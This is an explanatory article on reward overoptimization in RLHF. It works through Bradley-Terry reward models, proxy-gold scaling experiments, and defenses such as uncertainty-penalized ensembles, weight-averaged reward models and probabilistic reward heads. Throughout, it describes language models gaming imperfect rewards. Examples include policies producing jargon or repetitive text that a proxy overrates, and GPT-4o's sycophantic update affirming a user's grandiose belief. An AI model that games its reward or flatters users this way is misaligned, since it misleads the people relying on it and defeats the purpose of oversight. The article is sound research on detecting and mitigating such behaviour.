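# Reward Model Ensembles versus Rule Decomposition as Defenses against Reward Overoptimization

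## What is reward overoptimization?

Reward overoptimization is training a language model to raise an imperfect measure of quality past the point where its answers improve. At first, the score and the real quality of the answers rise together. Later, the score keeps rising while the quality falls, because the easiest way left to raise the score is to produce answers that the measure overrates. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

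Language models are vulnerable to reward overoptimization because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open-ended request. But people can usually tell which of two answers they like better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a text predictor into an assistant, developers collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives any answer a single score. The developers then adjust the first model, the policy, so that its answers score higher. The score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for a quality that training never measures directly.

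A well-known case of reward overoptimization is the April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which made the model extremely sycophantic. When one user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, the model endorsed the idea. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference data can reinforce such behavior when it gives too much weight to sounding supportive. Lambert also distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An overoptimized model earns high scores even on new prompts, but those scores don't accurately measure the quality of its responses.

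### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model usually starts out as a language model. Developers add a small layer that turns the model's final internal state into one number, r. Each training example consists of a prompt, the answer that a rater chose and the answer that the rater rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two scores to the choice:

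P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ squeezes any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then minimizes the loss

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

averaged over all pairs. If both answers get the same score, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13; if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13.

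The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. The loss also doesn't depend on why a feature predicts the raters' choices. If raters tended to choose longer answers because those answers were more informative, a reward model that simply counts length will reduce its loss, and it will still reward length in answers that contain nothing but padding.

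### Optimizing against the score

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which does not change the policy's parameters. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Increasing n makes the optimization stronger.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the parameters. The policy writes an answer and the reward model scores it, while a further network, the value model, estimates at each token (a word or piece of a word) what score to expect. The gap between outcome and expectation is the advantage, A. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. To keep each update small it tracks ρ, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and maximizes

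min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

Clipping stops a token from contributing to the update once its probability has moved in the desired direction by more than the margin ε.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping and drops the value model. The policy samples a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 2, 2, 2 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.7, so the first three get an advantage of about −0.6 and the last about +1.7. The update moves the policy toward the last answer, which provides the strongest training signal in the group even if the reward model gave it a 6 by mistake.

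PPO and GRPO commonly include a brake, a penalty on KL divergence. This quantity measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training. It is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities of the answer y under the policy and the reference model. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and it is zero when the two models are identical. Training then maximizes

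average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) restates the known exact solution, in which the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/λ). This formula exponentiates scoring errors. With λ = 0.5, an answer that the reward model overrates by 2 points gets e^4, or about 55, times the weight it should. A larger λ, which means a stronger penalty, shrinks that factor, but it shrinks the effect of deserved points in the same way. Lambert notes that many developers have dropped the penalty altogether when training models for reasoning, where a program can check the answer.

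### The proxy and gold experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality during optimization would have taken a very large number of human judgments, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score is called the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and measured the gold reward throughout without optimizing for it.

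The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast quality initially improves, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000 and found that it still held.

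With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 nats and the gain is 1 standard deviation of the gold score. Since KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, reaching this peak takes roughly 150 samples per prompt. At n = 60,000, the divergence is about 10 nats and a third of the peak gain is gone. At d = 4, the gain is zero, so the selected answers are on average no better than a single random sample. This requires a divergence of 16 nats, or about 24 million samples per prompt, so best-of-n rarely gets there in practice.

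Beirami and colleagues proved that the conversion formula, which earlier work treated as exact, is only an upper bound. For a model with two equally likely answers, the formula grows without limit as n increases, but the model can never move more than log 2, about 0.69 nats. The formula is accurate when each answer is so improbable that n samples seldom repeat, which is a reasonable assumption for long free-form text.

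For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. They look much more alike in a plot of gold reward against proxy reward.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, which suggests that policy size matters less than one might expect, but only two sizes were tested. The KL penalty stopped training earlier on the same curve and did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, though the team warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

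Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where a pattern such as "longer is better" no longer holds. This is their interpretation of the β term, and they did not isolate the effect experimentally. They also considered a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent noise, so that selecting high proxy scores partly selects lucky noise. If both parts are normally distributed with equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. The gold score therefore keeps rising with the proxy score, so this kind of noise cannot produce a decline.

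The gold reward is also a model's score, not ground truth. Experiments that rely on it cannot detect errors that the gold model shares with the people whose choices trained it, or differences between those choices and what people really want.

### Hacking as a possibility and as an event

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward overoptimization among the synonyms and near-synonyms of reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition of hacking that is older and stricter than the fitted curves. It defines a proxy as hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

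Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but unhackable, because no change that raises it makes the house worse. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Unhackable proxies are very rare. If the policy may choose its actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy and the true reward form an unhackable pair only if one of them is constant.

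The definition requires only that a harmful improvement exist somewhere, and training may never find it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to practice. It proves that, under certain conditions, true reward inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of sampling methods, including best-of-n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the same analysis also allows steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. It gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant, whose scores are all wrong but still rank every answer correctly, so best-of-n does no harm at any n. An error therefore matters to the extent that it ranks bad answers above good ones among the answers that optimization favors.

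### What the 2026 re-examination changes

The 2022 curves describe what happens as optimization gets harder, but they contain no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain in true reward from M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The policy's KL divergence from its starting point and log M, where M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, both limit how much the policy can reliably improve, and the smaller of the two sets the limit. A policy that stays too close to its starting point doesn't make full use of the data. Moving further than log M can support adds no dependable improvement and risks overoptimization. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold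 increase in comparisons.

They tested how the results depend on data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. For each proxy they found the best-of-n setting with the highest gold reward. Those peaks followed √log M closely, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.992 for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels. Log M fit almost equally well in that test, with an R² of 0.990, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two. The advantage of √log M was clearer for the larger proxies. Curves proportional to M or √M fit poorly in every case.

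This revision keeps the rise and fall reported in 2022 but changes how much data is needed to postpone the fall. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √log M by only 40 percent. The theory's ceiling also holds for any method of turning the comparisons into a score, so within the theory no combination of reward models trained on the same data can exceed it. The theory is simplified and assumes independent, normally distributed rewards and no knowledge from pretraining. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers without training a policy, and Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

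### Three defenses

If better data helps so little, the alternative is to change how the score is built. An uncertainty-penalized ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and subtracts a penalty when they disagree. Weight averaging merges several reward models into one by averaging their parameters. Rule decomposition replaces the single learned score with a list of separate requirements, which a language model acting as judge grades one by one. A proxy's errors may be specific to one reward model, shared by all of them because of their training data, or caused by qualities that the score doesn't measure. The defenses can be compared by which of these errors each one removes.

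## How do uncertainty-penalized reward model ensembles work?

An ensemble targets errors that are specific to one reward model. Its members tend to give similar scores to responses that resemble the training data, because the data constrain all of them. The data constrain scores for unusual responses less, so those scores depend more on chance differences in training and tend to vary between models. A policy trained against a single reward model can exploit that model's errors. In an ensemble, an error specific to one model makes the members' scores disagree, and the penalty for disagreement lowers the reward.

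### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three formulas for turning the members' scores R₁, …, R_k into a single reward:

mean: (R₁ + … + R_k) / k

worst-case: min(R₁, …, R_k)

uncertainty-weighted: mean − λ · variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the uncertainty penalty, not the KL penalty.

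Suppose that one of five reward models has learned to overrate confident-sounding jargon. A hacked response full of jargon gets a 6 from that model and a 1 from each of the others, while an honest response gets similar scores from all five. With λ = 0.5, the formulas give:

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Worst-case | Uncertainty-weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacked | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
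| Honest | 1.8, 1.7, 1.9, 1.8, 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | about 1.8 |

The hacked response's scores differ from their mean by 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the variance is (16 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 4 and the penalty is 2. The honest response has a variance of only 0.004. Best-of-n sampling would therefore return the hacked response if it used the mean, and the honest response if it used either of the other formulas. Any λ above roughly 0.05 would reverse the ranking here. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked well in their experiments.

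Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring give different results when more members make the error. If four members give the hack a 6 and one gives it a 1, the variance is still 4 but the mean is 5. The penalized score is then 3, so the hack wins. Worst-case scoring still rejects it because the minimum is 1. However, worst-case scoring would also reject an excellent response that received the same five scores because one member misjudged it. If all five members give the hack a 6, none of the formulas helps.

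The penalized score of 0 in the table is lower than any member's score, which is odd. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, explain it as the result of an approximation. They imagine an adversary who can shift probability from high scores to low ones but pays a cost, τ, for doing so. The adversary's best move leaves a reward of

−τ · log(average of e^(−R_i/τ))

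A very large τ gives the mean, and a τ near zero gives the minimum. In between, the formula is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is uncertainty-weighted scoring with λ = 1/(2τ). The two match exactly if the scores follow a normal distribution, but the hack's scores, four 1s and one 6, are far from normal. At τ = 1 (λ = 0.5), the full formula gives the hack about 1.2. The honest response still scores higher, but by much less than under uncertainty-weighted scoring.

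Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance version for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate the finer shape of a distribution well. Even the variance estimate is rough, with a typical relative error of about 71 percent for five members and normally distributed scores. They also suggest setting τ equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty, which removes the need to tune λ. At the KL coefficient of 0.01 used by Coste and colleagues, λ would be 50, whereas they worked with values such as 0.1 and 0.5. Hahami and colleagues suspect that a hand-tuned λ compensates for variances that don't match the real uncertainty, but they ran no experiments.

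### Making the members differ

Coste and colleagues trained all members from the same pretrained language model, with the same data and settings, and changed only the random seed. The seed determines the starting values of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the training examples. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, mentions bootstrapping as another option, in which each member trains on its own random resample of the data. Coste and colleagues preferred to give every member the full dataset because training on less data makes each one less accurate.

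Members that differ in this way don't necessarily make different errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which Gleave and Irving trained bootstrapped ensembles of language reward models. Disagreement between members was only weakly related to how wrong they were. When Gleave and Irving used disagreement to choose which comparisons to label next, the result was no better than choosing at random. They attributed this partly to all members coming from the same language model.

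A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so each ensemble member can end up with a different one. If one member's scores are all five points below the others', that member nearly always supplies the minimum, and worst-case scoring effectively uses a single model. Different zero points can also distort the variance. *RewardUQ* addresses this by adding a term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero, a step it describes as crucial and often overlooked.

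### The 2023 experiment

Coste and colleagues adapted the proxy and gold experiment of Gao and colleagues. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. Most results come from ensembles of five proxy reward models with 44 million parameters each. To make the training data, a fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each of about 46,000 prompts, and the gold model picked the better one. Human annotators often disagree on roughly a quarter or more of comparisons, so the researchers also made a second version of the dataset with 25 percent of the labels flipped.

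The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With clean labels, all three formulas (mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted) ended about 30 percent above the average gold score of the single reward models, and none declined. With noisy labels, the gain was about 75 percent (the abstract says up to 70), and the mean overoptimized while worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring did not.

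Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, twenty times as large, which lowered the policy's final gold score. This is as one would expect, because a KL penalty discourages good and bad changes alike, whereas an uncertainty penalty has little effect on a response if the ensemble members agree on it.

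The team also tracked how much the members disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized the mean, but only about 20 percent under uncertainty-weighted scoring. So a policy that maximizes the mean does move toward responses on which the members conflict, as in the jargon example. The small increase under the penalty is weaker evidence that the policy avoided errors, because the policy was trained to keep the variance low and could have done so while still making them. Only the gold score can show whether it avoided them.

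Adding a fourth member to a three-member ensemble made a noticeable difference, but adding a fifth did little. The ensembles also kept an advantage across different amounts of preference data and with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, about the size of the policy, so their benefit added to the gains from larger reward models and more data.

The synthetic labels don't test how ensembles handle systematic rater errors. The gold model applies a single consistent standard, and the added noise is random. Real raters also repeat the same mistakes, such as favoring longer answers. These mistakes are much harder for an ensemble to handle than random noise because every member can learn a mistake that runs through the whole dataset. All the experiments used one collection of instructions, answers of at most 256 tokens, and a policy that is tiny by current standards. Coste and colleagues called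 for tests on other datasets, with larger models, and in settings where developers keep collecting new preferences during training.

### Cheaper ensembles

Five full reward models take about five times as much computation to train and run as one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces this by freezing the pretrained model and training a small set of additional parameters for each member. Even less computation is needed if all members share one network, called the backbone, and differ only in the final layer, or head, which turns the network's internal state into a score.

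Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, tested the shared backbone with three heads and worst-case scoring. The policy and reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. After PPO, the gold reward was similar to that of an ensemble of three separate models, but the shared backbone used less memory and training time. They used three members because they read earlier work as showing no gain from a fourth or fifth, although Coste and colleagues had reported a clear gain from the fourth.

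Sharing more parameters saves more but leaves less room for the members to differ. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. *RewardUQ* found that this advantage is conditional. Its comparison included LoRA ensembles, ensembles of small neural-network heads on a frozen backbone, and two methods that need only one model, dropout and the Bayesian linear head (described below). Dropout switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the score changes. The test rewarded confidence in correct rankings of response pairs and penalized confidence in wrong ones.

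No method performed best in every setting. When the backbone was a general-purpose language model, LoRA ensembles and dropout did better than methods that freeze the backbone, since they can adapt the network itself. The frozen-backbone methods improved a great deal when the backbone had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million preference pairs. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. The comparison did not include training a policy, so it measures the quality of the uncertainty estimates but not how well they prevent overoptimization.

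### Uncertainty from a single reward model

A Bayesian linear head replaces the ensemble with a calculation. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal state, z. Instead of one set of weights, the method keeps a normal distribution over all the weights that are plausible given the training data. The uncertainty of a response's score is then

√(zᵀH⁻¹z)

where the matrix H records how much the training pairs varied in each direction of the internal state. A response that points in a direction with little training data gets a large uncertainty. In *RewardUQ* this method scored highest in most settings, though it lost to the ensemble of small heads on one of the three training datasets.

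Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, train the reward model to output a distribution directly. Their model, PURM, has two heads, one for the mean μ of a response's reward and one for its standard deviation s. The probability that the first response beats the second is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over both distributions:

P = average of σ(z), with z drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂²

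Ordinary preference pairs are enough to train both heads. If the chosen response trails by 2 points and there is no spread, P is 0.12. A standard deviation of 2 in z raises P to about 0.22, so training widens the distributions on pairs that the model gets wrong. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the same spread lowers P from 0.88 to about 0.78, so training narrows the distributions on pairs that the model gets right.

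PURM penalizes a response in proportion to how much its distribution overlaps, on average, with those of other responses. It doesn't use s itself as the penalty because a wide distribution matters little if the response is far better or worse than all others.

Sun and colleagues compared PURM with a five-member ensemble, using 8-billion-parameter reward models. PURM's uncertainty was low on ordinary chat and higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese, while the ensemble's was about the same on all of them. PURM's uncertainty also rose as the team reversed more of the training labels, up to half of them, but the ensemble's did not follow this pattern. This second result is hard to reconcile with that of Coste and colleagues, whose ensemble members disagreed much more after training on noisy labels. Their reward models were far smaller, which may explain the difference, but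 nobody has tested that. If the result on unfamiliar topics holds generally, it is a serious problem for ensembles, because the penalty has to work on unfamiliar responses.

### Do the gains hold for larger models?

Sun and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO on each kind of reward and measured its win rate against GPT-4o, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With a single reward model, the win rate peaked at 49.1 percent after 640 training steps. All three ensemble formulas delayed the peak to step 896 but barely changed its height: 47.0 percent for the mean, 47.8 for uncertainty-weighted scoring and 50.3 for worst-case scoring. A Bayesian ensemble of several heads reached only 40.7 percent. PURM peaked at 54.7 percent after 960 steps.

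At this size, the ensembles delayed overoptimization but did not improve quality much. The comparison somewhat favors PURM because Sun and colleagues tried several penalty strengths for their own method but only a λ of 0.5 for the ensemble. They took that value from earlier work, whose reward models may have produced scores on a different scale. They also gave no error bars, so differences of one or two points mean little.

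Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) report less favorable results in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained policies with a variant of GRPO on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and following the AlpacaFarm instructions that Coste and colleagues had used. Their ensembles had three members and a penalty based on the standard deviation instead of the variance. The table gives the percentage of responses that a gold model preferred to a reference response at the end of training.

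| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Single reward model | Ensemble of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 |

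On AlpacaFarm, training with the single reward model made the policy worse than it had been before training. The ensemble prevented most or all of this damage but left the policy about where it started. On summaries, the ensemble did worse than the single model every time. The smallest policy was already badly overoptimized with the single model, reaching about 56 percent during training before falling to 21, and it finished even lower with the ensemble. One of its summaries was mostly the word "help" repeated.

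Ono and colleagues used ensemble members smaller than the single reward model to keep the total size comparable, which could partly explain the results. But when they repeated the Pythia 1B test with three full-sized members, the win rate was 5.9 percent, no better than before. The results also call for caution because Ono and colleagues were testing a competing method, they used three members where Coste and colleagues had found four to be better, and the ensemble results for four of the six rows come from a single training run. Still, the pattern suggests that the success of 2023 depended partly on the task.

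None of these four teams trained a policy with more than 3 billion parameters against an ensemble. *RewardUQ* tested some kinds of reward model with up to 32 billion parameters, without training a policy, and found that the uncertainty estimates improved less and less as the models grew. It attributes this to larger models being more overconfident.

Ono and colleagues' method gives another hint about scale. It uses one reward model and measures how far that model's final layer would have to change before a response's advantage switched sign, from reinforcing the response to suppressing it. Responses whose advantage flips sign easily get less weight in the update, or even a reversed one. On summaries with the 1-billion-parameter policy, this raised the final win rate from 21 to 60 percent with almost no extra computation. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, the win rate rose only from 87.3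 to 89.0 percent, in a single run. The plain reward model had already done well on that task, so there was little left to gain.

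## What does averaging reward model weights do that averaging scores does not?

Averaging the weights of several reward models produces a single model, which takes no more compute to run than one member of an ensemble. In theory, averaging weights also does more than averaging scores to suppress quirks that only a few members learned. But a single model gives a single score, so there is no disagreement between members to penalize.

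Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) introduced this method for reward models in *WARM*, short for weight averaged reward models.

### The procedure

WARM starts from a pretrained language model already fine-tuned on examples of good responses. It adds a scoring layer and at first trains only that layer. Each reward model to be averaged then starts with the same trained layer, because a randomly initialized one would cause large early updates that distort what the network learned in pretraining.

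Next, the team trains M copies separately on the same preference data. The copies get the data in different orders and use slightly different learning rates and dropout probabilities. They also start from different checkpoints from the earlier fine-tuning, saved after 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps.

The last step averages each parameter across the copies:

φ_WARM = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M

If a connection has weight 0.2 in one copy, 0.3 in another and 0.7 in a third, it has weight 0.4 in the averaged model. Training takes as much compute as it does for an ensemble of M full models, but the policy then trains against only one model.

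Averaging helps only if the copies differ. Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging several checkpoints from one training run, which takes less compute, but the results were worse. Late checkpoints were too similar to each other, and early ones were less accurate.

### Why the averaged model works at all

Averaging the weights of two good networks can easily produce a useless one. Suppose two tiny reward models both score a response as its accuracy minus its jargon. In the first model, unit 1 detects accuracy and adds to the score, while unit 2 detects jargon and subtracts from it. In the second model, the units swap roles. When the weights are averaged, each unit responds half to accuracy and half to jargon, and its output weight is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the averaged model gives every response a score of zero.

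Two networks are linearly mode connected if nothing like this happens anywhere on the straight line between their weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured the damage as an error barrier:

barrier = highest error on the line − average error of the two networks

"Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" tested pairs of image classifiers that started from the same weights but saw the training data in different orders. It measured how much the error rose along the straight line between the two networks' weights, and counted a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier. When the starting weights were random, the error rose to the level of random guessing for all but the smallest network. The barrier disappeared when the two copies instead split off from a shared run at least 3 percent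 of the way into training for one network, and at least 20 percent for a larger one.

Pretraining can provide this shared start. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) found no barrier between image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. Ramé and colleagues found the same for their reward models, which they tested on 92,000 pairs of summaries from policies that had not produced the training data. Models on the line between two members ranked these pairs at least as accurately as the members' own accuracies would predict, though the gains were less than one percentage point.

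Shared pretraining doesn't guarantee a connection, though. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed, yet they fell into two groups that were well connected internally but had barriers between them. One group relied on the words the two sentences shared, and the other relied on syntax. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) reports a similar pattern in image classifiers, where fine-tuned models without a linear connection to the original relied on different cues.

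Models with the same shortcut also average smoothly, so a smooth average is no evidence that the members are sound. Weight averaging usually needs members with a shared start, and Neyshabur and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from the same weights make similar mistakes. A score ensemble can instead include separately pretrained members. Weight averaging may eventually be able to include them too. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes ways to align the matching parts of two networks before averaging, which can reduce or even remove the barrier. Nobody has yet used this to build a reward model that resists overoptimization. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) still lists a shared early training path or such an alignment as the usual requirement.

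### From p to p²

When the members' weights are close together, a response's score changes almost linearly from one member to another, so averaging the weights gives nearly the same score as averaging the scores. Ramé and colleagues found that the two methods were about equally accurate on most data. They expected the methods to differ on features that only some of the training runs learn, a prediction they derived from a simplified reward model.

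This model has two layers. The first detects features of a response, and the second determines how much each feature counts toward the score. A run that learns a feature has a 1 for it in both layers, and a run that doesn't has a 0 in both. The feature's weight in the score is the product of the two numbers. If each run learns the feature with probability p, then over very many runs:

score averaging: average of (layer 1 × layer 2) = p · (1 × 1) + (1 − p) · (0 × 0) = p

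weight averaging: (average of layer 1) × (average of layer 2) = p × p = p²

Averaging weights mixes the layers of different runs, so a detector that only a few runs learned feeds into a second layer that comes mostly from runs without it. When scores are averaged instead, each run's first layer feeds only its own second layer.

The table applies this to a sound feature that most runs learn, a memorized quirk that few runs learn, and a shortcut that every run learns, such as preferring longer answers.

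| Feature | p | Weight under score averaging | Weight under weight averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound feature | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Memorized quirk | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Universal shortcut | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The sound feature outweighs the quirk by 4.5 to 1 under score averaging and by about 20 to 1 under weight averaging. In a finite ensemble, p is the share of members that learned the feature. A quirk in one of two members gets a weight of 1/2 when the scores are averaged and 1/4 when the weights are. A quirk in one of six members gets 1/6 and 1/36. Ramé and colleagues expect a network with L layers to give a feature a weight of p^L, which would make the contrast larger.

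The universal shortcut keeps its full weight under both methods, but it is 1.23 times as strong as the sound feature under weight averaging, compared with 1.11 times under score averaging. The formula favors features that many runs learn, whether or not they relate to quality. Weight averaging would therefore suppress a subtle sign of real quality that only one run in five learns, just as it suppresses the quirk. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies mainly on a summary's length, the averaged model probably will too.

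The derivation assumes that features don't overlap and that a run learns each one completely or not at all. Real networks satisfy neither condition exactly, so the ratios illustrate a tendency but don't predict its size.

### The test with swapped labels

Ramé and colleagues swapped 25 percent of the training labels at random to test whether weight averaging reduces memorization. No general rule predicts which labels were swapped, so a reward model that agrees with many of the swapped labels must have memorized them.

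The weight-averaged models agreed with the swapped labels less often than the score-averaged ones, by up to about 6 percentage points. They were also slightly less accurate on the correct training labels. On held-out summaries of the same kind, weight averaging roughly matched score averaging or did slightly better. On summaries from new policies, it was more accurate by at most about 2 points.

These results fit the prediction that weight averaging suppresses what only some runs learn. Most of a reward model's accuracy comes from features that all the runs learn, so the effect on accuracy is much smaller than a ratio of 20 to 1 might suggest. Testing with random swaps also favors weight averaging, as it did score ensembles, because different runs memorize different swaps.

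### The summarization experiments

The main experiments involved summarizing Reddit posts. A large language model, PaLM-L, chose the better summary in each training pair. Ramé and colleagues trained ten small reward models on these choices and ranked them by accuracy on summaries from new policies. The six-member version of WARM averaged the weights of the best six. A larger reward model provided the gold reward.

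In best-of-n sampling, with n up to 1,000, WARM chose better summaries than the best single reward model or a score ensemble. PaLM-L preferred WARM's choices to randomly selected summaries up to 92.5 percent of the time. But quality kept improving as n grew, so this test provides little evidence about overoptimization.

Reinforcement learning did produce overoptimization. The experiments used a variant of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, with a KL penalty. The gold reward rose and then collapsed for every kind of reward model, but with WARM it rose higher and collapsed later. This was also true when 25 percent of the labels in the reward models' training data were swapped. WARM worked best with a weaker KL penalty than a single reward model needed, so the policy could move further from its starting point before quality fell.

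The headline result comes from the experiment with clean labels, where a policy trained against six weight-averaged reward models for 3,500 steps won 79.4 percent of comparisons with one trained against the best single reward model for 3,000 steps. PaLM-L judged these comparisons and had also labeled the reward models' training data. The win rate therefore shows only that the WARM policy matched PaLM-L's preferences more closely.

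Averaging all ten models delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect this is because the last four models were less accurate than the first six. Adding models therefore doesn't necessarily help, even though the final model takes the same compute to run.

The comparison with score ensembles is less conclusive because WARM was tested against a weak version of the ensemble defense. To save computation, the team used a score ensemble of only two members. WARM with two members did clearly better in reinforcement learning, which is a fair comparison, but the team did not test six averaged models against a six-member score ensemble. The ensemble also used the plain mean, without the uncertainty penalty and the additional members that had helped in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

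### Later merging research

Most later research on merging has had other goals. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, averaged policies instead of reward models. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) used merging to build reward models that can score answers about images. Two studies from 2026 give indirect evidence about when merging works:

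- *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) merged language models that specialize in different customer support tasks. Going from three specialists to four did not raise the average score. This resembles the result with ten reward models, although WARM's members all learn the same task.
- *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) found that models trained with reinforcement learning lose much less performance in a merge than models trained on labeled examples. Reward models learn from labeled pairs, so this advantage may not extend to them.

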